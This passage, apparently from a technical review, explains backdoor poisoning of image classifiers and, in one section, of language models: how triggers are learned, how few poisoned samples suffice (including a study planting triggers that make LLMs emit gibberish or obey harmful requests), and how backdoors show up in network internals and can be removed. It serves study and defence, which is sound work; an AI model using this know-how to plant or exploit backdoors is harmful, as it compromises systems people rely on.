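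The checkerboard's fine detail is also a weakness, because it lies at the top of the frequency range, where blurring and compression remove the most. JPEG compression at quality 85 or lower cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1%. The coarser two-by-two pattern survived compression better. With 100 poisoned images and the pattern twice as strong at test time as in training, the attack still succeeded 98.44% of the time at quality 85 and 52.67% at quality 50.

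## Why do networks learn triggers so readily, and how little poisoned data is enough?

Networks have learned triggers as different as a white square, a cartoon and a checkerboard from tens or hundreds of poisoned images. The usual explanation is that a trigger is a shortcut, an easily learned cue that lets the network predict the training label without using the content that should determine it.

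### What makes a trigger easy to learn

A trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, whereas frogs differ in colour, pose and background. A linear classifier shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern v to n images and gives them all the target label. With cross-entropy loss, one training step on these images changes the target class's weights by

Δw = η Σ (1 − pᵢ)(xᵢ + v)

Here η is the step size, xᵢ is the i-th image without the trigger, and pᵢ is the probability the model already gives the target label. Early in training, that probability is close to zero for mislabelled images, so the change is roughly η(nv + Σxᵢ). A hundred poisoned images therefore move the weights a hundred times as far in the direction of v as one does. The images themselves differ and partly cancel out, so apart from the average image they share, their combined effect grows only about tenfold.

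The trigger also appears with the same label every time. A cue that is common in ordinary images makes a worse trigger, because those images have many different labels. This is probably why Barni and colleagues' brightness ramp suited digits but not traffic signs.

Networks also learn simple patterns more easily, which may partly explain why they learned a regular checkerboard far better than random black and white pixels.

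But we can't use the idea of a shortcut to predict whether a particular model can learn a particular trigger, or how many poisoned images that would take.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, trace the vulnerability to capacity that the real task leaves unused. Take a linear classifier for images of three pixels, where the third pixel is always dark and has the value 0. Its score is

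s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The last term is zero for every clean image, so w₃ can have any value without changing any clean prediction. An attacker who lights up the third pixel in some images and relabels them determines w₃. The digit experiments of Gu and colleagues were close to this case, since the corner where they put the trigger was dark in all the clean images.

Manoj and Blum measure this with the memorization capacity. They start from the correct classifier for a two-class problem and look for k separate sets of inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data. A model family can memorise these sets if, for every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, it contains a classifier that gives the assigned labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data. The memorization capacity is the largest such k. For linear classifiers of images with d pixels,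 where ordinary images vary in only s independent directions, it is at least d − s. In the three-pixel example, this lower bound is 3 − 2 = 1.

"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proves that a backdoor attack with wrong labels is possible if the model family can memorise at least one set of triggered images, and impossible under the paper's conditions if it can't. A family that can memorise k such sets can hold k backdoors at once, which is consistent with Barni and colleagues planting two signals in one network.

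The number of poisoned images that guarantees success is of the order of

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the model family can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear because the proof assumes a learner that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. Learning theory guarantees that a classifier that fits enough triggered images will also give the target label to most new ones, however many clean images are added.

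The attacker doesn't need to know which directions ordinary images leave unused. If an image has far more pixels than there are directions in which ordinary images vary, a random pattern lies almost entirely in the unused directions. The noise pattern used by Chen and colleagues resembles this case, and their attacker knew nothing about the training set.

If ordinary data fill a solid region, a linear classifier that is correct throughout the region has no capacity left to memorise anything else. A more flexible model may still have some. Suppose a model classifies numbers between 0 and 1 and can switch its answer up to 10 times across that range. If the correct rule needs only 4 switches, the model can memorise at least three extra sets of inputs.

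The theory fits deep networks only loosely. The VC dimension of a network with millions of weights is huge, so the formula guarantees a successful attack only with far more poisoned images than the 75 that Tsipras and colleagues needed for the patch attack. The proof also covers only poisoned images with wrong labels. When the labels are right, a learner can fit every poisoned image and ignore the trigger, as happened when Tsipras and colleagues put a plain patch on images of the target class. Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but whether the network learns it depends on the training data and method.

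### A training trigger can be too strong

Flynn and colleagues worked out the effect of trigger strength exactly for a simple model. Images in the two classes, +1 and −1, have Gaussian (bell-shaped) variation around the centres μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share φ of the whole training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each image and relabels it +1. The pattern v has length 1, so α is the trigger strength. A linear classifier then learns weights θ by minimising its average loss plus a penalty on large weights. The analysis assumes that the number of pixels and the number of training images are of similar size, as they often are in practice.

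The backdoor depends on how far θ points in the direction of the trigger. For squared loss, the average is

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty. The curve rises to a peak at α = √(B/C) and then falls. With made-up values of A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0.25, h is 1.6 at a strength of 1, reaches its peak of 2 at a strength of 2, and is down to about 0.94 at a strength of 8.

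Multiplying h by α helps to explain the fall. The product, Aα²/(B + Cα²), is the amount the trigger adds to the score of a poisoned training image. It levels off at A/C, which is 8 in the example, because raising the score further wouldn't reduce the training loss. A very strong trigger reaches that level with a small weight. If the attacker uses a weaker trigger at test time, the small weight adds too little to the score to change the classifier's answer. This may be why Lin and colleagues found that models trained on strong triggers failed to respond to faint ones.

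The peak exists because Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger at a fixed strength, just as a sticker on a stop sign has a fixed size. They prove that h also peaks and eventually falls to zero for logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy.

Their second finding is that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. Faintly marked images act like labelling errors, as they probably did in the face-recognition tests, while a strong trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned images separately. The effect depends on the training set being finite, which leaves random error in θ. The more strongly θ points towards μ, the less that error matters. In a calculation for two CIFAR-10 classes, random error accounted for 19.67% of the variance in the classifier's score.

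The third finding is that the best trigger points in the direction in which ordinary images vary least. For squared loss, the choice of pattern affects h only through the quantity

vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the images within a class, I is the identity matrix, λ is the size of the penalty and τ is a positive constant. Along a principal direction with variance s², this equals 1/(λ + τs²), which is largest where s² is smallest. If clean images vary a lot in some direction, any weight there adds noise to their scores, so training keeps the weight small. A pixel that is always dark has no variance and offers no such resistance, which is the case of spare capacity again. These results assume that the trigger is nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes, which is true of most patterns in images with thousands of pixels.

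Flynn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a common deep network, on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. They first used a two-by-two-pixel trigger in the corner. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then fell. When they varied the direction of the trigger instead, the directions with the least variance worked best. These results are good evidence that the effects aren't limited to linear classifiers, though they come from one network and one pair of classes.

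The face-recognition results that Chen and colleagues published in 2017 provide a second check. With noise blended into test images at 0.1, the attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Poisoned images | Training blend 0.1 | Training blend 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| 230 | 8.69 | 5.06 |
| 577 | 27.96 | 6.80 |
| 1,154 | 44.90 | 14.17 |

The stronger training blend did worse in all four rows, but at a test blend of 0.5 it did better in three and tied at 100% in the fourth. The theory can account for this reversal because attack success depends on the test strength times h(α), minus the classifier's pull towards the true class, which also grows with α. The best training strength is therefore somewhat below the peak of h and moves closer to it as the test trigger gets stronger.

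Clean accuracy also fits, since it was higher with the stronger training blend in all eight comparisons, four with noise and four with Hello Kitty. But attack success with Hello Kitty at a test blend of 0.1 shows no clear pattern. When the training blend increased from 0.02 to 0.05, attack success fell with 115 and 577 poisoned images and rose with 230 and 1,154.

### What changes when a network learns its own features

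The theory of Flynn and colleagues covers linear classifiers, but deep networks learn their own features during training. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how this feature learning affects the trigger strength an attacker needs. Their data are also two Gaussian clouds, but the trigger is equally strong in training and at test. They define the poisoning rate π as the poisoned share of the class that supplies the poisoned images, so with two equal classes π is twice the poisoned share of the whole training set.

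Their classifier is a single artificial neuron with a squared term:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

The feature uᵀx measures how strongly a pattern u is present in the image, and β sets the weight on its square. In the version without feature learning, β is zero, so the classifier is linear. In the version with feature learning, u is the pattern that responds most strongly to the trigger.

In the linear version, training on the poisoned images gives the weights a component along the trigger that is proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a test image then changes its score in proportion to πα². To keep this change constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

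With the squared feature, training makes β proportional to πα². The squared feature is about α² on a triggered test image, so the score changes by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep that change the same as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). If the attacker has one hundredth as many poisoned images, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the feature-learning one.

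Suppose a clean classifier can tell the two classes apart 93% of the time, and the attacker wants a 90% success rate. For π = 1%, the formulas for rare poisoning give a required trigger strength of about 25 without feature learning and 6 with it. For π = 0.01%, they give about 251 and 19. If the trigger lies along a principal direction of the data, its strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean images in that direction. With or without feature learning, no trigger is strong enough to succeed 100% of the time. The limit in this example is about 98.5%, because random variation between images leaves a few too far on the correct side of the boundary.

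The linear result agrees with Flynn and colleagues, whose expression Aα²/(B + Cα²) is also proportional to the poisoning rate times α² when both are small.

Seddik and Seddik's explanation of which triggers are cheap contradicts their own formula. The strength an attacker needs is proportional to 1/T, where

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

T is large when the trigger points in directions where the data vary little, although they write that it is large where the data already vary. Suppose an image has two pixels that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. A trigger on the first pixel has T = √(1/100) = 0.1, and a trigger on the second has T = 1, so the trigger on the first has to be ten times as strong to have the same T. The theory is therefore also consistent with Flynn and colleagues on the best direction. The mistake doesn't affect the two exponents.

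The evidence from images is weaker than it first appears. Seddik and Seddik measured the averages and covariances of pairs of classes, such as ships and birds, from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with those values and trained the single neuron on the points instead of the images. With π between 1% and 36%, the exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4, as the theory predicts for Gaussian data.

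They also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and a weaker trigger was enough with it at every poisoning rate they tried. This supports the direction of the effect and fits the view of Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is a strong but misleading feature. The exponent of −1/4 is less certain for real networks, since it comes from one neuron whose feature already matches the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let the neuron learn u by gradient descent, its response to the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

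### The four budgets side by side

The table shows how much data each family of attacks poisons, as a share of the whole training set and as a share of the images with the target label. For example, 30% of the images of one MNIST digit is about 3% of the training set.

| Trigger and dataset | Source | Poisoned images | Share of whole set | Share of images with the target label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
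| Patch, wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Tsipras and colleagues | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | Very high |
| Blended noise, wrong labels, faces | Chen and colleagues | 115 | 0.02% | About 20% for an average person | 97%, with a stronger test trigger |
| Label-consistent, visible corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Tsipras and colleagues | 75 | 0.15% | 1.5% | Above 50% for half the classes |
| Label-consistent, faint four-corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Tsipras and colleagues | 300 | 0.6% | 6% | High, with a full-strength test trigger |
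| Ramp, correct labels, MNIST | Barni and colleagues | About 1,800 | About 3% | 30% | 49% to 73%, equal strength at test |
| Wave, correct labels, 16 traffic signs | Barni and colleagues | About 200 | About 1.25% | 20% | 78% to 93%, strongest test trigger, seven easiest classes |

The blended attack poisons by far the smallest share of the whole training set, but only because the face dataset has so many classes. Among images with the target label, the poisoned share is about the same as in the wave signal attack.

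Barni and colleagues may also have overstated how much more poisoned data the signal attack needs than other attacks, because they measured it as a share of one class. They concluded that they had to poison about ten times as large a share as attacks with wrong labels, and cited an earlier attack that needed 1% to 4%. They don't specify what the 1% to 4% is a percentage of. If it refers to the whole training set, the gap disappears, because 20% to 40% of one digit is only 2% to 4% of MNIST.

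The table can't rank the attacks, because the networks, datasets and test triggers differ. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how much such details matter by recreating published attacks and changing one part of the set-up at a time. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time on a small, older type of network, but as little as 18% of the time on ResNet-18. The success rate of a poisoning attack without a trigger, aimed at a single test image, fell from 88% to about 19% when the developer used a more common training method with flips and crops. Their benchmark tests attacks under the same rules, so it is a better basis for comparison than figures from separate papers, but it covers only attacks whose poisoned images are correctly labelled.

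### Does a larger dataset need more poisoned images?

A larger dataset gives protection only if the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned images. In that case, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned images when the dataset becomes ten times as large.

The theories disagree about whether the number or the fraction of poisoned images matters. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number matters because the learner fits every poisoned image, however many clean ones there are. Seddik and Seddik's theory models a single neuron, which can't fit every image and balances its errors across the whole set, so an attack with a fixed trigger strength needs a fixed fraction of poisoned images. They offer this result as an explanation for attacks that need a nearly constant number of poisoned images, but it explains them only in part. If the dataset became 20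 times as large and the number of poisoned images stayed the same, their formula would still require a trigger about 2.1 times as strong.

The best experimental evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

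The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Larger models might learn faster from each example, which could have offset the extra clean text, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack was about equally effective.

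Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. But when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the model had to see more of them in total to learn the trigger. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

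For image classifiers, the main lesson is that a tiny percentage of poisoned data doesn't mean a model is safe. The figure of 250 doesn't apply to them, and it isn't clear that the number of poisoned images needed stays constant as the dataset grows. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of an image dataset, so the number of poisoned images grew with it. If only the number mattered, the attacks should have become more successful, but the four they tested showed no consistent trend. Two of the four were backdoors with correct labels. This is evidence against a simple rule based on either the rate or the number, at least for attacks like these.

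Training schedules may be part of the reason. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, while image classifiers go through their training set repeatedly. If a developer doubles the dataset but keeps the number of training steps the same, the network trains on each poisoned image half as often.

The number of poisoned images needed can also depend heavily on the trigger, even on a single dataset. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a face-recognition network trained on clean data, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. Eleven images blended with noise were enough for a success rate of 99.86%, while it took 1,154 images blended with a Hello Kitty picture to reach 92.70%. They blended the noise more strongly in both training and testing, which probably explains part of the difference.

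### Clean images can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where extra clean data strengthens a backdoor. Most of their experiments use language models, but one uses a small network that classifies MNIST digits.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a network on correctly labelled digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. To test whether the patch had become a general trigger, they added it to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training. The network labelled only 9.8% of these images as 7.

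Next they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, with correct labels and without the trigger. The patch now made the network label 60.5% of the test digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the number of poisoned images and training steps hadn't changed. Without the patch, the network labelled at most 0.3% of test digits as 7. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the patch's success rate fell to 6.2%, so the effect didn't come simply from having more data.

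Clarke and colleagues explain this by how the network learns which features predict a label. In the poisoned data alone, every digit from 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can attribute the label to the shapes of the digits. Adding clean images rules this out because they contain the same shapes with other labels, and only the patch still predicts a 7. The explanation resembles a theory of Pavlovian conditioning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that accompanies the light, until the light starts to appear without food.

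They also describe the effect with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L measures how strongly the model learns the trigger, from 0 to 1. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. Apart from the trigger, q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the label to the ordinary content and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is only 0.03 without clean data. Adding 10,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 0.69, while adding 10,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With unlimited matching data, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

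The formula can't explain why one language model learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. It also doesn't capture other runs, in which more clean data weakened the backdoor again when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

Most attacks on image classifiers already provide the helpful contrast between clean and poisoned images. Gu and colleagues, for example, kept the clean original of every image they poisoned. The dilution effect may therefore help explain why ordinary dirty-label attacks need so few poisoned images. It would be more surprising to a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone, finds no backdoor, and then adds the batch to a larger dataset, where the backdoor could appear.

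The same contrast is missing when the attacker leaves the labels correct. Clean images of the target class then have the same label as the poisoned ones, so the network can learn to classify the poisoned images without using the trigger. Making the poisoned images harder to recognise, as Tsipras and colleagues did, is another way to keep the network from relying only on the rest of the image.

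## What does the hidden association look like inside the network?

What a network learns about a trigger is in its weights and affects its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Gu and colleagues looked at both in their own backdoored models.

Gu and colleagues plotted the 16 first-layer filters, each a five-by-five grid of weights, in two of the digit networks, one trained on the single bright pixel and one on the small pattern. Some of the filters appeared to be devoted to the trigger. They judged this only by eye, but it is plausible for a lone bright pixel, because pen strokes are usually several pixels wide and a filter tuned to an isolated dot would respond to little else.

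They found no such filters in the traffic-sign detectors, so they averaged the last convolutional layer's activations over clean signs and over signs with the sticker, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker didn't change the other neurons' activations. Multiplying the three groups' input weights made the backdoor do more damage after retraining, which is further evidence that these neurons matter.

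Gu and colleagues think the difference arises partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many scales and angles. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine them into shapes, so the detector may build up its recognition of the sticker over several layers. This explanation is stronger for scale than for angle, because they resized the stickers but did not tilt them. Colour may also have contributed, because American warning signs are yellow and the detector probably already had filters that responded to a yellow square.

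### When the association forms

Li, Koren and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns poisoned images in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and on clean images. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in every case, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The three slower attacks were Barni's sine wave and two that manipulate the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned images generally fell faster for more successful attacks.

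*BackdoorBench* (2024) offers an explanation based on gradients. For each weight, it divided the square of the average gradient by the variance of the gradient across images. A high ratio means the images push the weight in the same direction. For example, if four poisoned images push a weight by 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3, the variance is 0.5 and the ratio is 18. If four clean images push it by −3, −1, 2 and 4, the ratio is about 0.03. In experiments with blended triggers, the ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training, and the poisoned images' gradients were also larger. But when only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, there were too few poisoned images to dominate training.

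*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a very simple network learns the trigger first. The researchers added a two-layer side branch that ran from the image straight to the classifier, and averaged its output with the main network's. Under five attacks, the side branch had a higher attack success rate but lower clean accuracy than the main network during the first few passes through the training data. After one pass with the patch attack, the side branch grouped most poisoned images tightly, while the main network often still placed them near their true classes. The side branch had more trouble learning complex triggers, and the main network could then learn the backdoor instead.

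However, networks don't always learn the backdoor early. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss on images with a small patch sometimes fell more slowly than on clean images, although the backdoor eventually worked well. Data augmentation, which also disrupted the corner trigger in the label-consistent attack, probably caused the delay. Li and colleagues trained their backdoored models without augmentation, which may explain why they saw no delay.

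Correct labels can also hide the effect. *BackdoorBench* examined the 500 training images with the lowest loss early in training. None of them was poisoned when 5% of CIFAR-10 carried the label-consistent trigger, but all 500 were at 10%, a rate that poisons every training image in the target class. Li and colleagues also used 10%, so their results for attacks with correct labels may not apply to attacks that poison only part of a class.

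The choice of target labels matters too. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and with a trigger that slightly warps the image. With one target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. It lagged behind clean accuracy when each class had its own target label (an all-to-all attack), and stayed near zero over the first ten passes through the training data when the poisoned images had random labels. The lag makes sense because an all-to-all attack works only once the network can recognise the original class. With random labels, the network has no single label to associate with the trigger, so it can fit the poisoned images only by memorising them.

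### Measuring the shift that a trigger causes

A neuron can respond to a trigger without causing the wrong answer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested causation more directly by adding the trigger's effect to the network's activations for clean images and removing it from the activations for triggered ones.

A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers. An extra classification token collects information from the whole image, and the model bases its answer on that token's final state. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, 12 in the models studied here. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's existing numbers,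 so each token holds a running total.

To find the backdoor direction, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger. For layer l they computed

r = (1/n) Σ (x_t − x)

Here x is the list of activations for a clean image at that layer, x_t is the list for the same image with the trigger, and n is the number of pairs. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and adding the trigger changes them from (1, 4) to (4, 8) for one image and from (2, 1) to (5, 5) for another. The shift is (3, 4) both times, so the average shift r is also (3, 4). In practice the shifts vary between images, and averaging them removes much of the image-specific variation.

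The researchers then ran two tests known as activation steering. In one, they added r to the activations of clean images and counted how many the model gave the target label. In the other, they subtracted r from the activations of triggered images and counted how many the model labelled correctly again. They applied r either to the classification token alone or to all the tokens. For the summary results, they used the layer where the combined effect of the two tests rose most sharply.

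They also removed the direction from the weights permanently:

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

W is a weight matrix whose output adds to the running total, and r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. The formula subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along r̂. In the example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If the original matrix outputs (5, 0), the amount along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂. Karayalçin and colleagues made this change to the layer that creates the tokens and to the output of every attention layer and MLP, so no part of the model could add to the total along r̂.

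They applied these tests to ready-made backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. The averages for the 33 models whose attacks had originally succeeded at least 90% of the time were, in per cent:

| | Original model | Steering the classification token | Steering all tokens | Direction removed from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images given the target label | 97.7 | not reported | not reported | 6.7 |
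| Clean images given the target label after adding r | not applicable | 67.6 | 93.7 | not applicable |
| Triggered images labelled correctly | 2.1 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 64.7 |
| Clean accuracy | 82.8 | not applicable | not applicable | 82.0 |

Removing the direction from the weights disabled most of the backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Steering was less effective, particularly at restoring the right answer. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that steering is sensitive to its settings, which they did not try to tune. Steering also acts at only one layer, so later layers may detect the trigger again, whereas the change to the weights affects every layer.

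The best steering results are weaker evidence for a single direction than they seem, because a vector for all tokens contains a separate shift for each part of the image. Changing the weights is a stricter test, since it removes the same direction from every token.

### What the projection also removed

The exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training set poisoned, removing the direction cut its attack success rate only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Every other attack's success rate fell below 5%. Different parts of a blended cartoon may cause different shifts, so one direction doesn't capture them all. But blended triggers caused no such problem on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

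The table shows a less obvious problem with the target class. Its figures are percentages for CIFAR-100 models with 5% of the training set poisoned. Target-class recall is the share of clean target-class images that the model labels correctly.

| Trigger | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Target-class recall, before | Target-class recall, after |
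|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 78.7 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
| TrojanNN, a patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 99.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 90 | 0 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 75.8 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA, a faint pattern that differs between images | 98.0 | 0.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
| BPP, a reduction in colour levels | 98.2 | 0.0 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 73 | 38 |

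The TrojanNN model could no longer recognise the target class at all, so its attack success rate of zero may only mean that it had stopped giving the target label. This barely affects overall accuracy because each class is only 1% of the test set. The direction evidently contains part of what the model uses to recognise real members of the target class, as well as its response to the trigger.

The results on TinyImageNet are more convincing, because removing the direction disabled the backdoor with little loss of recall on the target class. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the success rate of the TrojanNN patch fell from 99.8% to 0.8%, and target-class recall fell from 92% to 88%. For the faint SSBA pattern, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 0.1% and recall from 94% to 90%.

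After the edit, the 33 models labelled only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with their clean accuracy of 82.0%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting or covering some of the picture. The CIFAR-100 results fit that explanation. The edited model with the small BadNets patch labelled 80.7% of triggered images correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 81.8%, while the one with the TrojanNN patch labelled only 55.7% correctly.

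The main limitation of the method is that making the pairs of images requires the trigger. Researchers can therefore use it to study known backdoors, but a developer who suspected an unknown one would first have to reconstruct its trigger.

### Patches, blends and changes that vary with the image

By steering at one layer at a time, Karayalçin and colleagues could also see where in the model each trigger took effect.

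Fixed triggers, such as patches and blended cartoons, put the same pattern in the same place in every image. Adding their average shift to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. The shift differs between tokens, because one may contain the cartoon's ear and another its bow, but each token's shift is similar across images. Steering the classification token alone had almost no effect in these layers, because information about the trigger had not yet reached it. The effect of steering it then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack.

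For warps and other changes that depend on the image, the average shift worked less well in the earliest layers, presumably because the change to any one token varies too much between images. But the warp, the SSBA pattern and the colour reduction reached the classification token sooner than the fixed triggers did. For the SSBA pattern, the rise came around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect these small changes in each token separately, whereas it has to recognise a fixed trigger by its position.

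They found a similar contrast when they trained two other kinds of transformer on TinyImageNet. For a patch, steering all the tokens worked from the start, but steering the classification token worked only in the last few layers. For a warp, steering all the tokens began to work a few layers in, and the classification token responded from around the middle. (One of these models has no classification token, so they used the average of its tokens instead.)

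*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It separated the model's representation of an image into contributions from MLPs and from individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, most of them in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. This fits what each part does, since attention can carry information about a patch from one corner to the rest of the image, while an MLP, which works on each token separately, can process a change that is present everywhere.

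He and colleagues divide the trigger families mainly by how much of the image the trigger covers, but Karayalçin and colleagues found that blends behaved like patches because both are fixed. Neither result settles how the clean-label families work inside a transformer. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only attacks with wrong labels, so they did not test the label-consistent attack or Barni's signals.

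Karayalçin and colleagues also made adversarial examples by altering clean images by up to 8 levels out of 255 so that the models misclassified them. They compared the resulting internal shifts with the backdoor direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. For CIFAR-100 images that the models gave the target label, the average similarity at the sixth layer was 0.68 for the warp and 0.77 for the colour reduction, but only 0.03 for the patch. Small adversarial changes can apparently imitate a faint trigger much more easily than a visible patch.

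### A few neurons or a direction?

A direction is a list with one number for each neuron, so a few dedicated neurons are the special case where only a few of those numbers are nonzero. Suppose a trigger causes a shift of total size 4 in a layer of 16 neurons. It could change one neuron by 4, or all 16 by 1, since √(16 × 1²) is also 4. Both shifts follow a single direction, but removing the one changed neuron would erase the first shift, while removing any one neuron would barely reduce the second.

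The best evidence for neurons dedicated to the backdoor comes from removing them. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) scaled each neuron's weights slightly up or down to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of these errors were the target label, even without a trigger. They then removed the neurons most sensitive to this scaling. In a small digit network, removing two neurons from the second layer left attack success at 0.43% and clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from a later layer worked less well and cut clean accuracy to 92.48%.

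In a larger network, disabling the backdoor can mean removing hundreds of neurons. Wu and Wang removed 233 of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18 (about 5%), which reduced the success rate of a blended attack from 100% to 0.46% and clean accuracy from 94.82% to 93.44%. Some of the removed neurons may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. The test also shows only that the backdoor depends on neurons in this group, and others may still carry traces of the trigger.

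*BackdoorBench* looked for neurons dedicated to the trigger without removing any. It used a set of images that was half clean and half poisoned, and calculated what share of the images that most strongly activated each neuron were poisoned. It then recorded the highest share in each layer. Attacks tended to succeed more on network designs where these shares were high, which suggests that a successful backdoor usually has at least one neuron that responds mainly to triggered images. But many other neurons may also respond, more weakly. Hou and colleagues add that the layers where poisoned and clean images separate best vary with the attack, so a search confined to the last layer can miss the backdoor.

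The evidence for a direction comes from convolutional networks as well as transformers. Abad and colleagues, in their work on substitute triggers, calculated the same average shift in the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19. When they passed it through the final layer, it raised the target label's score a lot and changed the other scores little. That shows how the shift produces the wrong answer, but almost any change that leads reliably to one label would do the same. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) provides stronger support because it tested an intervention. When the trigger was known, a linear edit to the weights removed 99% of the backdoor on average and kept 96% of clean accuracy, across image classification and captioning models.

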